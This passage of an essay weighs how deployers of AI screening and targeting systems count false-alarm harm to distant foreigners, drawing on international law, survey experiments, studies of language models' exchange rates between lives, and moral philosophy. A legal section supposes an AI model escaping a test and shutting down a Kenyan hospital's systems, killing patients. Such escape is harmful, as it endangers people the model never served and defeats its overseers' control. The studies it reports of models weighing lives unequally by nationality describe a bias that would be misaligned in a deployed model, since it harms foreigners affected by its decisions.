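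The company tried the kind of bargain that Coase would later describe, compensating some farmers and offering to buy the right to send smoke over their land, but Washington State restricted land ownership by foreigners. The farmers could not expect much from Canadian courts either, because those courts did not normally hear claims about damage to land in another country. The two governments eventually took over the dispute. A joint commission recommended $350,000 for the damage up to the start of 1932, and in a 1935 treaty Canada agreed to pay it and to send later damage to arbitration.

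The United States claimed about $2 million for the following years. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded $78,000, mostly for damaged farmland and timber. They rejected claims by local businesses that had lost trade when the farmers became poorer, because the connection was too remote.

The tribunal's final decision, in 1941, held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal also set something very like a threshold for the smelter. The company had to install instruments to measure sulphur dioxide and weather, and keep hourly emissions below limits that varied with the season, time of day and wind. The smelter could keep operating, but it had to emit less when the gas was likely to do more damage across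 the border.

The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had already accepted responsibility for the earlier damage, and the arbitrators relied heavily on US Supreme Court decisions about pollution between American states because they found so little international law on the subject. But the International Court of Justice has since confirmed that states have a general duty to prevent significant environmental harm to one another. In July 2025, eleven weeks after Clark told US agencies to consider only domestic effects, the court advised that this duty extends to greenhouse gases, though its opinion does not bind the United States.

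### Significant harm and due diligence

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in more detail in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles require a government to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment in other states, or at least to minimise the risk. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat parts of them as a statement of existing law.

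"Significant" harm is more than detectable, but it doesn't have to be serious or substantial, so the threshold is lower than in the Trail decision. The commission's definition of risk covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, which resembles a limit on expected harm.

The duty is one of due diligence, so a government that takes the required care has not broken the rule if an accident still happens. It must find out what could go wrong, require operators to get permission, have somebody assess the risk to people abroad, and warn and consult the countries that might be harmed. The more dangerous the activity, the more care it must take. One article also forbids a government to discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury when it gives victims access to its courts, which would have helped the farmers in Washington.

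These articles let governments negotiate a balance between the harm abroad and the value of the activity at home, rather than requiring a counted share of 1. They impose no duty for harm that is less than significant, so a foreigner's minor loss has a counted share of zero even if the operator could have avoided it at little cost.

### Whether the rule reaches software

The main obstacle to applying the articles to AI is that they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The commission had in mind things like smoke, polluted water and radiation, and deliberately left out harm from economic policies. Suppose an AI model escaped from a test in California and shut down the computers of a hospital in Kenya, and patients died. Lawyers could argue that the articles apply because the deaths are physical, or that they don't because only data crossed the border.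 A bank's decision to close a remittance firm's account causes harm only through money, so it almost certainly falls outside the articles.

One delayed payment is trivial in international law, but a government could in principle add up a hundred thousand wrongly blocked transfers and claim for them together. The United States could do this for its farmers in the Trail Smelter arbitration, although one scorched field was also trivial. Evidence would be harder to get. An instrument in a field can measure sulphur dioxide, but a bank's threshold is secret, and the people affected often don't know that software caused the delay. The arbitrators' requirement of clear and convincing evidence would defeat most such claims before anyone discussed how much harm was acceptable.

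Due diligence would be the easiest part to apply. A government could require developers to seal off dangerous tests, assess their models' effects on people abroad, and notify foreign victims quickly. SB 53 already requires some risk assessment, and it partly meets the articles' standard because its definition of catastrophe isn't limited to harm in one country. A government that knew an industry was dangerous but had no such rules would find it harder to claim it had made a reasonable effort.

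Lawyers have also tried to base a duty for cyberspace on the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. This duty applies even when nothing physical, such as smoke or water, crosses the border. But the state must know about the acts, and a government rarely knows in advance that a model will break into something by accident. UN members have agreed on a similar principle for computer networks only as a voluntary norm, and both Britain and the United States have questioned whether the law yet contains any general duty of due diligence in cyberspace.

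Even if the duty were accepted, a government would have to be willing to enforce it. The United States pressed the claim of the Washington State farmers, and Canada had reasons to stay on good terms with the United States. Somalia would have to bring a claim against a country whose forces help it fight an insurgency. It would be trying to recover money for families who may not know that they lost it because of a false alarm.

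## Experiments on how people weigh distant victims

Where the law gives foreign victims no claim, their protection depends largely on whether the people who set thresholds care about them. When a London bank blocks a son's payment to his mother in Mogadishu, she is thousands of miles away, foreign, unknown to anyone at the bank, and recorded, if at all, only as part of a total. Any of these facts could lead the people setting the threshold to give her interests less weight. Psychologists and political scientists have studied them separately, and the effects differ.

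### Physical distance

Nearby victims are usually easier to help, more visible and more likely to belong to the helper's own community, so a preference for helping them may have nothing to do with distance. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tried to remove these other differences in five experiments, reported in *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013). They asked people how strong the obligation was to help a stranger in need, and varied how far away the stranger was while keeping other factors constant, such as how effective the help would be. Distance had no effect on the answers. A study that is too small can miss an effect, but Nagel and Waldmann also used Bayesian statistics, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect, and the results supported the same conclusion.

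The participants judged stories and gave up nothing themselves. Still, the result suggests that a bank's neglect of Mogadishu has little to do with physical distance. Factors that accompany distance probably matter more, such as how little the bank learns about the harm its mistakes cause there. The bank could learn more by collecting information about that harm.

### Nationality in a sharing game

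Nationality makes a difference, though a small one when the stakes are small. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a game about sharing money. Each player started with 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes of the average wage in their country, and chose how many to give to a partner, who faced the same choice. The experimenters doubled whatever a player gave. If both players gave everything, they would double their money, but each could do better by keeping their own units. Over 12 rounds, players met partners from their own country, partners from other countries and partners of unknown nationality.

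Players gave away about 41% of their units on average, and gave more to compatriots than to the others. The gap was 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small. It was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries, and ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. Most players made hypothetical choices, but in three countries the researchers paid some of them real money and found no difference in favouritism between the two groups.

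Part of the gap may reflect self-interest rather than sympathy, because players expected compatriots to give more in return. A deployer setting a threshold would not have that motive, because an innocent person flagged by a camera has nothing to give back. When players knew their choices would appear online under a pseudonym, they gave more to everyone, but the gap stayed about the same. Publishing thresholds might likewise make deployers more careful in general without making them treat foreigners as carefully as residents.

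Players could only give or withhold, and Romano and colleagues caution that their game is not ideal for studying the wish to harm foreigners. They attribute the gap in giving to favouritism towards compatriots rather than hostility towards outsiders. People might treat enemy civilians much worse than they treated the foreigners in this game.

### Nationality in war

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war with Iran. Respondents read that the United States could continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 of its soldiers, or force a surrender by bombing an Iranian city. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, their later summary, reports that 56% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. A separate group read about a conventional attack with the same death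 toll, and 67% preferred it.

A third group read that the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that slightly less than half preferred the strike, but Stanford News (2017) reports that 60% would have approved of it. People can approve of a decision they would not have made themselves, so asking about approval makes the public look more tolerant than asking about preferences.

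Killing 2 million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers means killing 100 civilians for each soldier saved. A respondent who preferred that and considered only lives must have valued an Iranian civilian's life at less than a hundredth of an American soldier's. But respondents may have considered other things, such as punishing Iran, which had started the fighting in the story, or a government's duty to the soldiers it sends to war.

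A recent version of the survey makes the literal reading even harder to believe. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 3,000 Americans a similar story, varying the number of expected deaths. The shares below come from adding up the responses in the paper's supplement, and each is based on about 200 people.

| American deaths if the ground war continues | Prefer a strike that kills 100,000 Iranians | Prefer a strike that kills 2 million Iranians |
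|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

Support rose steadily with the number of Americans at risk but depended much less on the number of Iranians who would be killed. When 1,000 or fewer Americans would die, a twentyfold increase in Iranian civilian deaths had no detectable effect on support, and at the highest American toll it reduced support by only 14 points. More than a fifth of respondents were willing to kill 2 million people to save 100 soldiers, or 20,000 for each soldier. Hardly any of them can have made that choice by multiplying lives by a weight. Slovic calls this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings about deaths do not grow in proportion to the number of dead.

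Attitudes to punishment also mattered. Among people who supported few harsh policies at home, 10% preferred the strike that would kill 100,000, compared with 47% of those who supported the most. The apparent tendency to value foreign lives less may therefore be partly a desire to punish an enemy.

Comparisons also changed the answers. Later in the survey, about 40% of people who had first read about the strike that would kill 2 million supported the smaller strike, compared with about 33% of those who had read about the smaller one first. The smaller strike presumably seemed merciful beside the larger one. Officials choosing a threshold could make a similar mistake if they first saw a much harsher one.

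### How the question changes the answer

Respondents to the Iran survey had to choose between two terrible options. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key question from that survey and varied the wording. They say in OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* that they surveyed 2,500 Americans through the polling company YouGov. One group received the original wording, while others could give their views without having to pick either option. UMass Amherst reports that over 80% agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of an attack. Respondents asked to think about law and ethics before the question about the city were much less likely to support the strike, whatever they knew or believed about the law.

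Carpenter and Montgomery conclude that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. That is a bold inference, because a survey cannot reproduce the anger and fear of a war, and a real president might not raise the ethical questions first. Even so, the effect of the wording suggests that a deployer who had to write down the harm to outsiders before choosing a threshold might choose a different one. Carpenter later worried about the surveys themselves, and *Breaking Bad?*, by Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, tested whether reading such scenarios affects how people understand the laws of war.

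The Iran scenario also compares foreign civilians with American soldiers, so respondents who favoured the soldiers may not have been reacting to nationality alone. *Weighing Lives in War* comes closer to isolating the effect of nationality. It used a fictional US operation in Afghanistan that might kill bystanders, who were foreign civilians in one version and American civilians in another. Respondents were significantly more willing to accept the foreign deaths. This is almost a direct test of the counted share, although it concerns how many bystander deaths an army accepts, not how sure the army must be of its target.

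Americans in these surveys give some weight to foreign lives. *Not Just a War Theory* found that most were willing to risk the deaths of some soldiers to avoid a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, and that they accepted fewer civilian deaths when the target was less important. But the study describes their judgements as heavily biased towards protecting soldiers and American interests.

### Friends, acquaintances and strangers

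People also favour those they know, whatever passport they hold. In a well-known experiment by Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend or relative at number 1 to a bare acquaintance at number 100. They then chose between money for themselves and $75 for somebody at a given position on the list. The amount they would give up fell quickly over the first few positions and more slowly after that. The curve has the form

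v = V / (1 + sN)

where N is the person's position on the list, V is the value with no discount, v is the discounted value, and s measures how steeply generosity falls.

A later experiment, *Social Discounting under Risk*, found that s was about 0.0436 when the reward was certain. At that value, someone would give up about $72 to give $75 to the person at number 1. They would give up about $52 for number 10, $24 for number 50 and $14 for number 100, which is 19% of the $75.

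In the earlier example, a false alarm does 50 units of harm and a miss does 100, which gives a threshold of 33%. If the deployer counted harm to the 100th-closest person at 19% of its full weight, the threshold would fall to about 8.5%. Most outsiders are not among the deployer's hundred closest people, so if the curve is taken literally, their weight would be even lower.

There is good reason not to apply the social discounting curve literally to false alarms, because the experiment measured gifts and a false alarm is a harm. Experiments have repeatedly found that participants accept pain to spare an anonymous stranger whom they will never meet again. They will even pay more to relieve the stranger's pain than similar pain of their own. *Social discounting of pain* points out that if the same curve applied to pain, people would instead prefer the stranger to suffer in their place.

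People who are stingy towards strangers may still be reluctant to hurt them, which is encouraging for outsiders. But someone deciding whether a stranger gets a painful shock knows exactly what the decision will do. A bank manager who lowers a threshold isn't hurting anyone in particular, and the harm comes weeks later through software and other people's decisions, so the manager may not feel the same reluctance.

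### One child with a name

In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested whether people care more about a victim they can identify. They paid participants $5 for an unrelated task and invited them to donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.17. In another of their experiments, adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced average donations from $2.38 to $1.43.

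Both groups read about foreigners far away, so neither nationality nor distance explains the gap. But later research suggests the effect is much smaller. A meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which explains 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was more noticeable when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph. Those conditions are more typical of a charity appeal than of most people with a blocked payment.

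Even that average may be too high. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) reanalysed the same studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They then repeated two of the original experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect of identification. The replication is not decisive, because its participants made hypothetical donations, whereas the original participants gave up real money. As in the Iran survey, people paid little attention to how many victims there were.

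A campaign that publicises individual victims of false alarms may therefore achieve less than its organisers hope. Statistics may not work much better, since officials who hear that a lower threshold will produce 70,000 false matches instead of 7,000 may not feel ten times as worried, although the cost rule does account for the tenfold increase.

### Choosing between two kinds of error

Criminal justice offers more direct evidence about thresholds than donations or approval of bombing do. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is exactly ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then under the cost rule a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

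Many Americans disagree with Blackstone. Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell surveyed more than 10,000 of them for *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023), and a majority considered wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, which would put the threshold at 50%. A sizeable minority considered wrongful acquittals worse, and would accept several wrongful convictions to prevent one. Earlier polls found that most Americans agreed with Blackstone, but respondents had to choose which error was worse and could not answer "equally bad".

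These surveys ask about errors in the respondents' own courts, where respondents could imagine being the defendant or the victim of a released criminal. An American choosing a threshold for Somalis faces only the second risk. Someone who considers the two errors equally bad at home might therefore accept many more false alarms abroad.

Experiments on shooting decisions vary who suffers from the error. Joshua Correll and colleagues (2002) had students play a video game in which Black and White men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, and the players had to decide quickly whether to shoot. They gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, and lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for sparing an armed one. Wrongly shooting an unarmed man therefore left a player 25 points worse off than sparing him, and wrongly sparing an armed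 man left the player 50 points worse off than shooting him. A player trying to score well should have shot whenever the probability of a gun exceeded one third, regardless of the man's race.

In one of the experiments, Correll's team used the players' errors to calculate how much evidence players required before shooting, and found that they required less to shoot a Black man. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin (2015) found the same tendency, though small on average, in a meta-analysis of 42 such studies. As with Meta's lower threshold for Palestinians, the result can't show whether players valued Black lives less or assumed that Black men were more likely to be armed. All the targets were men shown in American settings, so the game is evidence about race and not about foreigners.

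In other laboratory studies, participants look for faint signals, earning money for correct answers and losing it for errors. When the fines change, participants usually move their threshold in the right direction, but by less than the cost rule implies. If officials behave the same way, charging a deployer for false alarms would help less than the rule predicts, at least where people set the threshold by judgement instead of calculation.

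An experimenter could combine these designs to measure a distance discount directly. Participants would set the threshold for a screening system, and each false alarm would take money from the participant, a compatriot or a foreigner. The evidence of danger would stay the same, so any change in the threshold would show how much of the cost participants counted.

### How language models value lives

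Companies now use language models for work such as reviewing alerts, so a model's own weighting of false alarms could matter too. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. They put 500 outcomes to 23 models and gave each outcome a utility, a score that predicts how often the model will prefer it. To compare lives, they repeated the exercise with different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

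U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, and a and b differ by country. Setting two countries' utilities equal gives an exchange rate between their lives. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Americans also ranked below Chinese people, who ranked below Pakistanis. This is the reverse of a distance discount, at least if distance is measured from the model's American developer.

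The logarithm can turn a small difference in utility into a large ratio of lives. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b means that ten lives in one equal one life in the other. With half that gap, the ratio would be about three. The curve also means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10, which resembles the numbing in the Iran survey.

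A more basic objection is that the model had to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with GPT-4o, using two answer scales. The model again favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral answer, but it answered "no preference" for every pair when that option was available. Garrett and Mitchell's respondents also looked more even-handed when they had a neutral option.

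A forced choice between saving Americans and saving Japanese people is poor evidence about whether a model would set the same threshold for everyone. A model that sets thresholds can treat both groups equally, which the forced choice doesn't allow. This weakens the argument that forced choices reveal how a model would act when training may have taught it to sound neutral.

The exchange rates also depend on the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models choices between 50 outcomes, including lives saved in seven world regions. The models made the choices with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of outcomes barely changed, so a model that preferred saving a life to receiving money in one setting usually did so in the others. But for the median pair of outcomes, the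 highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a related test on how models rank countries, rewording the question without changing the task had much less effect.

If a model treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, and a shift of that size made it weigh false alarms 2.47 times less, its threshold would fall from 33% to about 17%. A deployer might unintentionally cause this by describing the job differently. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test legal, medical or security work, so the shift there could be larger or smaller.

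Other follow-ups have used forced choices on newer models. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a blog post by Arctotherium, reported that only one of the models it tested, Grok 4 Fast, valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. Its method is similar to that of Mazeika and colleagues and has similar weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers 2026 models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but its questions are about which countries the models trust and would like to see gain influence. The answers don't show how the models value lives, because a model could distrust a government and still value its citizens' lives as highly as anyone's.

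For everyday false alarms, the value of time may be more relevant than the value of a life. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked models how much compensation people in different countries should receive for a one-hour delay. The amounts varied by country and model, and some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. The study takes no position on whether the amounts should be equal, since wages and the actual costs of a delay also differ between countries.

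The choice would greatly affect a threshold. Suppose a model reviews payments, a missed fraud costs $100, and a false alarm delays the recipient by an hour. If the model counts that hour as a loss of $30 in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, it should block payments above a 23% chance of fraud in the rich country and a 1% chance in the poor one. Each amount might be a fair estimate of local wages, and an hour's pay might matter at least as much to the poorer recipient, but the model would block that person's payment on far weaker evidence.

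## How much weight outsiders' harm should get

Surveys and experiments can show how people treat distant victims, but not how they should treat them. Philosophers have argued about that for decades, mostly with examples from famine, pollution and war. Their answers imply different values of k, the weight a deployer gives to the harm from a false alarm. Some arguments lead to a k above 1, which means the deployer treats a harm it wrongly does to an outsider as worse than an equal harm it fails to prevent.

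### Equal weight

The argument for a k of 1 is that a harm is bad because of what it does to the person who suffers it, and that distance and nationality don't change that effect. A night in a cell is as frightening for a Kenyan as for a Canadian, so the two harms should count equally.

Peter Singer made this view famous in a 1972 essay on famine relief. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* quotes the essay's central principle, that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Singer saw no moral difference between helping a neighbour's child and helping a stranger ten thousand miles away. Critics find this too demanding because it seems to require people in rich countries to give away much of what they own. Setting k at 1 is less demanding because a deployer only has to count the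 harm it does itself and doesn't have to rescue anyone.

Officials and managers may reply that they have duties to their own people. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, answers that a strong intuition is not enough to justify favoring them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reported that his contemporaries had a similar intuition that they owed more kindness to people of their own race.

Singer therefore tests each kind of favouritism by asking whether it does good when everyone's interests count equally. Parents' favouritism towards their children passes, because suppressing it would cause misery for little gain. Some early kibbutzim, Israeli collective farms, raised children communally and discouraged special affection, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to hold their own. Favouritism towards one's own race fails, since it has done enormous harm and societies can reduce it. Favouritism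 towards compatriots is easier to defend, because it may be efficient for each government to look after its own citizens. But some governments have far more resources per citizen than others, and Singer concludes that people in rich countries can often do much more good abroad.

The efficiency argument is even weaker for thresholds. Dividing up the work of looking after people makes sense if somebody is looking after each person, but when a London bank sets its threshold, nobody involved has the job of looking after a family in Mogadishu.

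Setting k to 1 does not guarantee a high threshold, because misses may also harm strangers, whose losses count equally. Equal weight applies to harm rather than money. Losing $100 hurts a poor family more than a rich one, so a deployer that measures costs in dollars might need a k well above 1 to weigh the poor family's harm equally.

### Helping compatriots and harming foreigners

Even if governments owe their own citizens more help, it doesn't follow that they may harm foreigners more readily. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, collected cases in which international law lets a government treat its own citizens worse than foreigners. A government may generally conscript its citizens but not foreigners. It may dam a river to the disadvantage of its own people downstream, or let a factory's fumes damage their property, but it may not do either to people across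 a border. American law capped a nuclear power station operator's liability for an accident at $560 million. If the fallout had reached Canada, Goodin writes, the cap would not have applied under international law to damage to Canadians.

In these cases, citizens have a stronger claim than foreigners to their government's help but a weaker claim against the burdens it imposes. This is hard to reconcile with the view that shared nationality strengthens every duty, since governments would then have to be especially careful about burdening citizens. One explanation is that a country resembles a club whose members put up with burdens because they share the benefits. Outsiders have no claim on the benefits, but they shouldn't have to bear the burdens either. A man wrongly matched in a British police face search also benefits when the police catch burglars, but the children in Minab gained nothing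 from American targeting software. On this reasoning, k should be higher for foreigners than for residents.

Goodin rejects the club model because it would exclude people too disabled to contribute, and because many countries deny full benefits to foreign workers who do contribute. Goodin instead sees nationality as a way of dividing up work, much as a crowded beach has a lifeguard so that would-be rescuers don't get in each other's way, and a hospital assigns each patient a doctor. On this view, governments have special responsibility for their own citizens, but only in order to fulfil duties that everyone has to everyone. If someone has no effective protector, the duty falls to all governments together, and none of them should press its own citizens' claims strongly at that person's expense. Somali families may be close to this position, since their government has little influence over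 a British bank.

One weakness is that Goodin's evidence comes from law. Governments may have agreed not to pollute each other's air because they respect each other's sovereignty, not because they think harm to foreigners matters more than harm to their own citizens. Goodin concedes that law matches morality only roughly. Still, the cases show that people can accept special duties to help compatriots without giving less weight to harm done to foreigners.

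The philosopher Thomas Pogge reached a similar conclusion by moral argument. He allows people to protect relatives and compatriots before strangers, but ranks the duty not to wrong anybody above any duty to protect. A government could then spend more on protecting its own citizens than on protecting foreigners, but it could not wrongly harm foreigners to protect its citizens.

Special duties can still lower a threshold indirectly. If a government counts a miss double because it would harm citizens, the threshold becomes F/(F + 2M), the same as if it had halved the harm to foreigners. With F at 50 and M at 100, the threshold falls from 33% to 20%. Pogge's ranking has the opposite effect, because the deployer causes the harm from a false alarm, while somebody else usually causes the harm from a miss. If doing harm is twice as bad as failing to prevent it (k = 2), the two factors cancel and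 the threshold returns to 33%.

That only helps if acting on a false alarm counts as doing harm, because deployers have more freedom to favour their own people when they are only withholding something. A missile strike obviously does harm. A bank that freezes a transfer interferes with somebody else's money, but a bank that closes an account is arguably just withdrawing a service, and a developer that refuses a hospital access to a model is withholding help.

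Companies also have special duties, but these come mostly from contracts. In Goodin's example, a lease gives a landlord a new duty to house a tenant. The lease can't reduce what the landlord owes the neighbours, and a bank's promises to its shareholders can't reduce what it owes a stranger.

### Risks that bring no benefit

A strict duty not to harm is hard to apply when harm is only possible. A bank that screens payments always risks wrongly stopping one, so a complete ban on wronging strangers would rule out screening. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a person's right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks what can override it.

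In Hansson's view, greater total benefits are not enough to justify imposing a risk on someone. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing it would kill ten people on average, so minimising expected deaths means sending in the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him.

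Requiring everyone's consent does not work either, because any resident could veto all the cars in town, and the drivers could veto the resident's coal fire. Hansson instead proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage. Each risk need not bring its own benefit. A woman can reasonably accept fumes from a factory whose products she never buys if the products she does buy come from a factory that pollutes somewhere else. The system must also be fair, so it would fail if it left all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

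Hermansson and Hansson later developed a model for checking who has which role. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) explain in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* that it distinguishes the people who are exposed to a risk, the people who benefit and the people who decide. Its seven questions include whether those exposed benefit, have a say and have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker gains from their exposure. One person can have several roles, and in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) adds a step for identifying ethically troubling combinations.

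| System | Who decides | Who gains | Who risks a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face searches | Police | Residents | Mostly residents with custody photos |
| Screening of remittances | Banks and regulators | Banks and the public | Migrants and their families |
| AI-assisted air strikes | The attacking army | Its soldiers and citizens | Foreign civilians |

Police searches might meet Hansson's standard if the errors did not fall so heavily on Black and Asian people. Remittance screening is harder to judge because Somalis may gain more than anyone when a bank blocks money for al-Shabaab, but they have no say in how many legitimate payments it stops. Families in Minab were exposed to the risk but gained nothing from it and had no say in it.

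Hansson's rule would forbid imposing a risk on someone who gains nothing, unless the deployer changed the terms. For a delayed payment, full compensation might be enough. The deployer would then pay the whole cost of its false alarms, so its k would be 1. The recipient would be no worse off, whereas no payment can fully compensate someone who has died.

The rule also seems to rule out self-defence. A country under attack can't make its missiles benefit the people who live beside the launchers it bombs, and it couldn't defend itself if it could never put them at risk. But Hansson holds that strong enough reasons can override the right without cancelling it. This suggests that the country would still owe its victims something, such as an honest inquiry and help for the survivors.

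### One wrongful arrest against many small gains

Hansson's repairman example also raises the question of whether many small benefits can together justify a serious harm to one person. On Singer's view, they can. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon disagrees. Under his theory, contractualism, people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person can object only on their own behalf. In his best-known example, a technician trapped at a television station is getting painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. The station should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

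Nobody knows beforehand whom a threshold will harm. Scanlon originally compared people's complaints about how things turn out. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, compares their prospects instead, so the strength of each person's claim depends on what a policy offers them before anyone knows who will be unlucky.

Suppose a city of a million people is considering lowering its face-match threshold. Each year, this would prevent 20 burglaries that do £5,000 of harm each and cause one wrongful arrest that does £50,000 of harm. If the city adds up all the harm, it should lower the threshold, because it would prevent £100,000 of harm and cause £50,000. If it compares individual outcomes, it should not, because the arrested person's complaint is ten times as strong as any burglary victim's. If it compares individual prospects and everyone runs the same risks, it should, because each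 resident would avoid an average of 10p of burglary harm a year and take on an average of 5p of harm from wrongful arrest.

In reality, people with custody photos bear most of the risk. If only 50,000 residents have one, each of them bears a risk of arrest valued at £1 and gets the same 10p of protection. Each would lose 90p, and nobody else would gain more than 10p, so under Frick's approach the city should not change the threshold. Outsiders who bear risk but get no protection have an even clearer complaint.

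*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James, 2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If people can object to actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify, since almost any large policy leaves somebody badly hurt. If they can object only to expected outcomes, contractualism may differ little from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The custody photos suggest a partial answer to the second worry, because comparing individuals' prospects and adding up benefits lead to different decisions when the risk falls on a minority.

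Comparing outcomes can also be bad for innocent people. If a missed suspect would go on to kill someone, the victim's complaint is stronger than that of anyone held for ten hours. A contractualist who won't add up small benefits can't add up the harms of these detentions either, so the police could justify thousands of wrongful arrests to save one life.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues in its abstract that comparing prospects can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should get compensation. If the gamble was fair to everyone who took it, the person who lost seems to have no complaint. Yet Alvi Choudhury's claim to an apology surely doesn't depend on how unlikely his arrest was the day before.

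Contractualists can't give a single value of k, because k scales a total and they compare individuals. The nearest equivalent is a limit on the risk any one person bears, which a deployer could apply alongside the cost rule.

### Soldiers and foreign civilians

In 1999 NATO intervened in Kosovo entirely from the air. By Singer's count, none of its troops died in combat, while about 300 Kosovar, 209 Serb and three Chinese civilians were killed. Staying out of range protects soldiers but can put civilians in more danger. In 2009, after a war in Gaza, two pairs of writers argued over how much risk an army may shift from its soldiers to civilians.

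Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, proposed a code of military ethics. As Bohrer and Osiel summarise it in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, a state should protect its own civilians first, along with any others under its control, then its soldiers, and only then foreign civilians outside its control.

Kasher and Yadlin argue that a democracy's highest duty is to protect its citizens, and that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript. The state therefore needs a compelling reason to risk a soldier's life, and they don't think reducing the danger to civilians in territory it doesn't control is reason enough. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, add that terrorists are mainly responsible for that danger, because they hide among their neighbours. They accept that the army still has to limit the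 harm, and in a letter to The New York Review of Books they pointed out that it had made more than 150,000 warning phone calls during the Gaza operation.

In *Israel*, Margalit and Walzer (2009) opposed this ranking. Their guideline, quoted in *Bombing civilians* (Rocker, 2009), was that an army should take the same care around enemy civilians as it would around its own. They agree that a state has special duties to protect its citizens, so Israel could risk soldiers' lives to free hostages at Entebbe without owing foreigners a similar rescue. But when soldiers attack, they impose the risk themselves, and the nationality of the people they endanger becomes irrelevant. Warning residents by phone isn't enough, because the old, the sick and people with nowhere to go stay behind. Soldiers must sometimes accept danger to find out who is still there.

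Avineri, an Israeli political scientist, called the equivalence "preposterous" because no army treats an enemy's population as it treats its own. Margalit and Walzer replied that they weren't asking for that. They held that a state owes foreigners no health care or policing and has to protect them only when it is itself attacking. This is close to Pogge's distinction between protecting people and wronging them.

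Kasher and Yadlin also asked why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a terrorist's neighbour who chose not to leave. It need not be worth less for the soldier to bear more of the risk, because the soldiers' side decides when and how to attack and the neighbour does not. The point about conscripts would also mean, oddly, that the same family in Gaza deserves more protection from an army of volunteers than from an army of conscripts.

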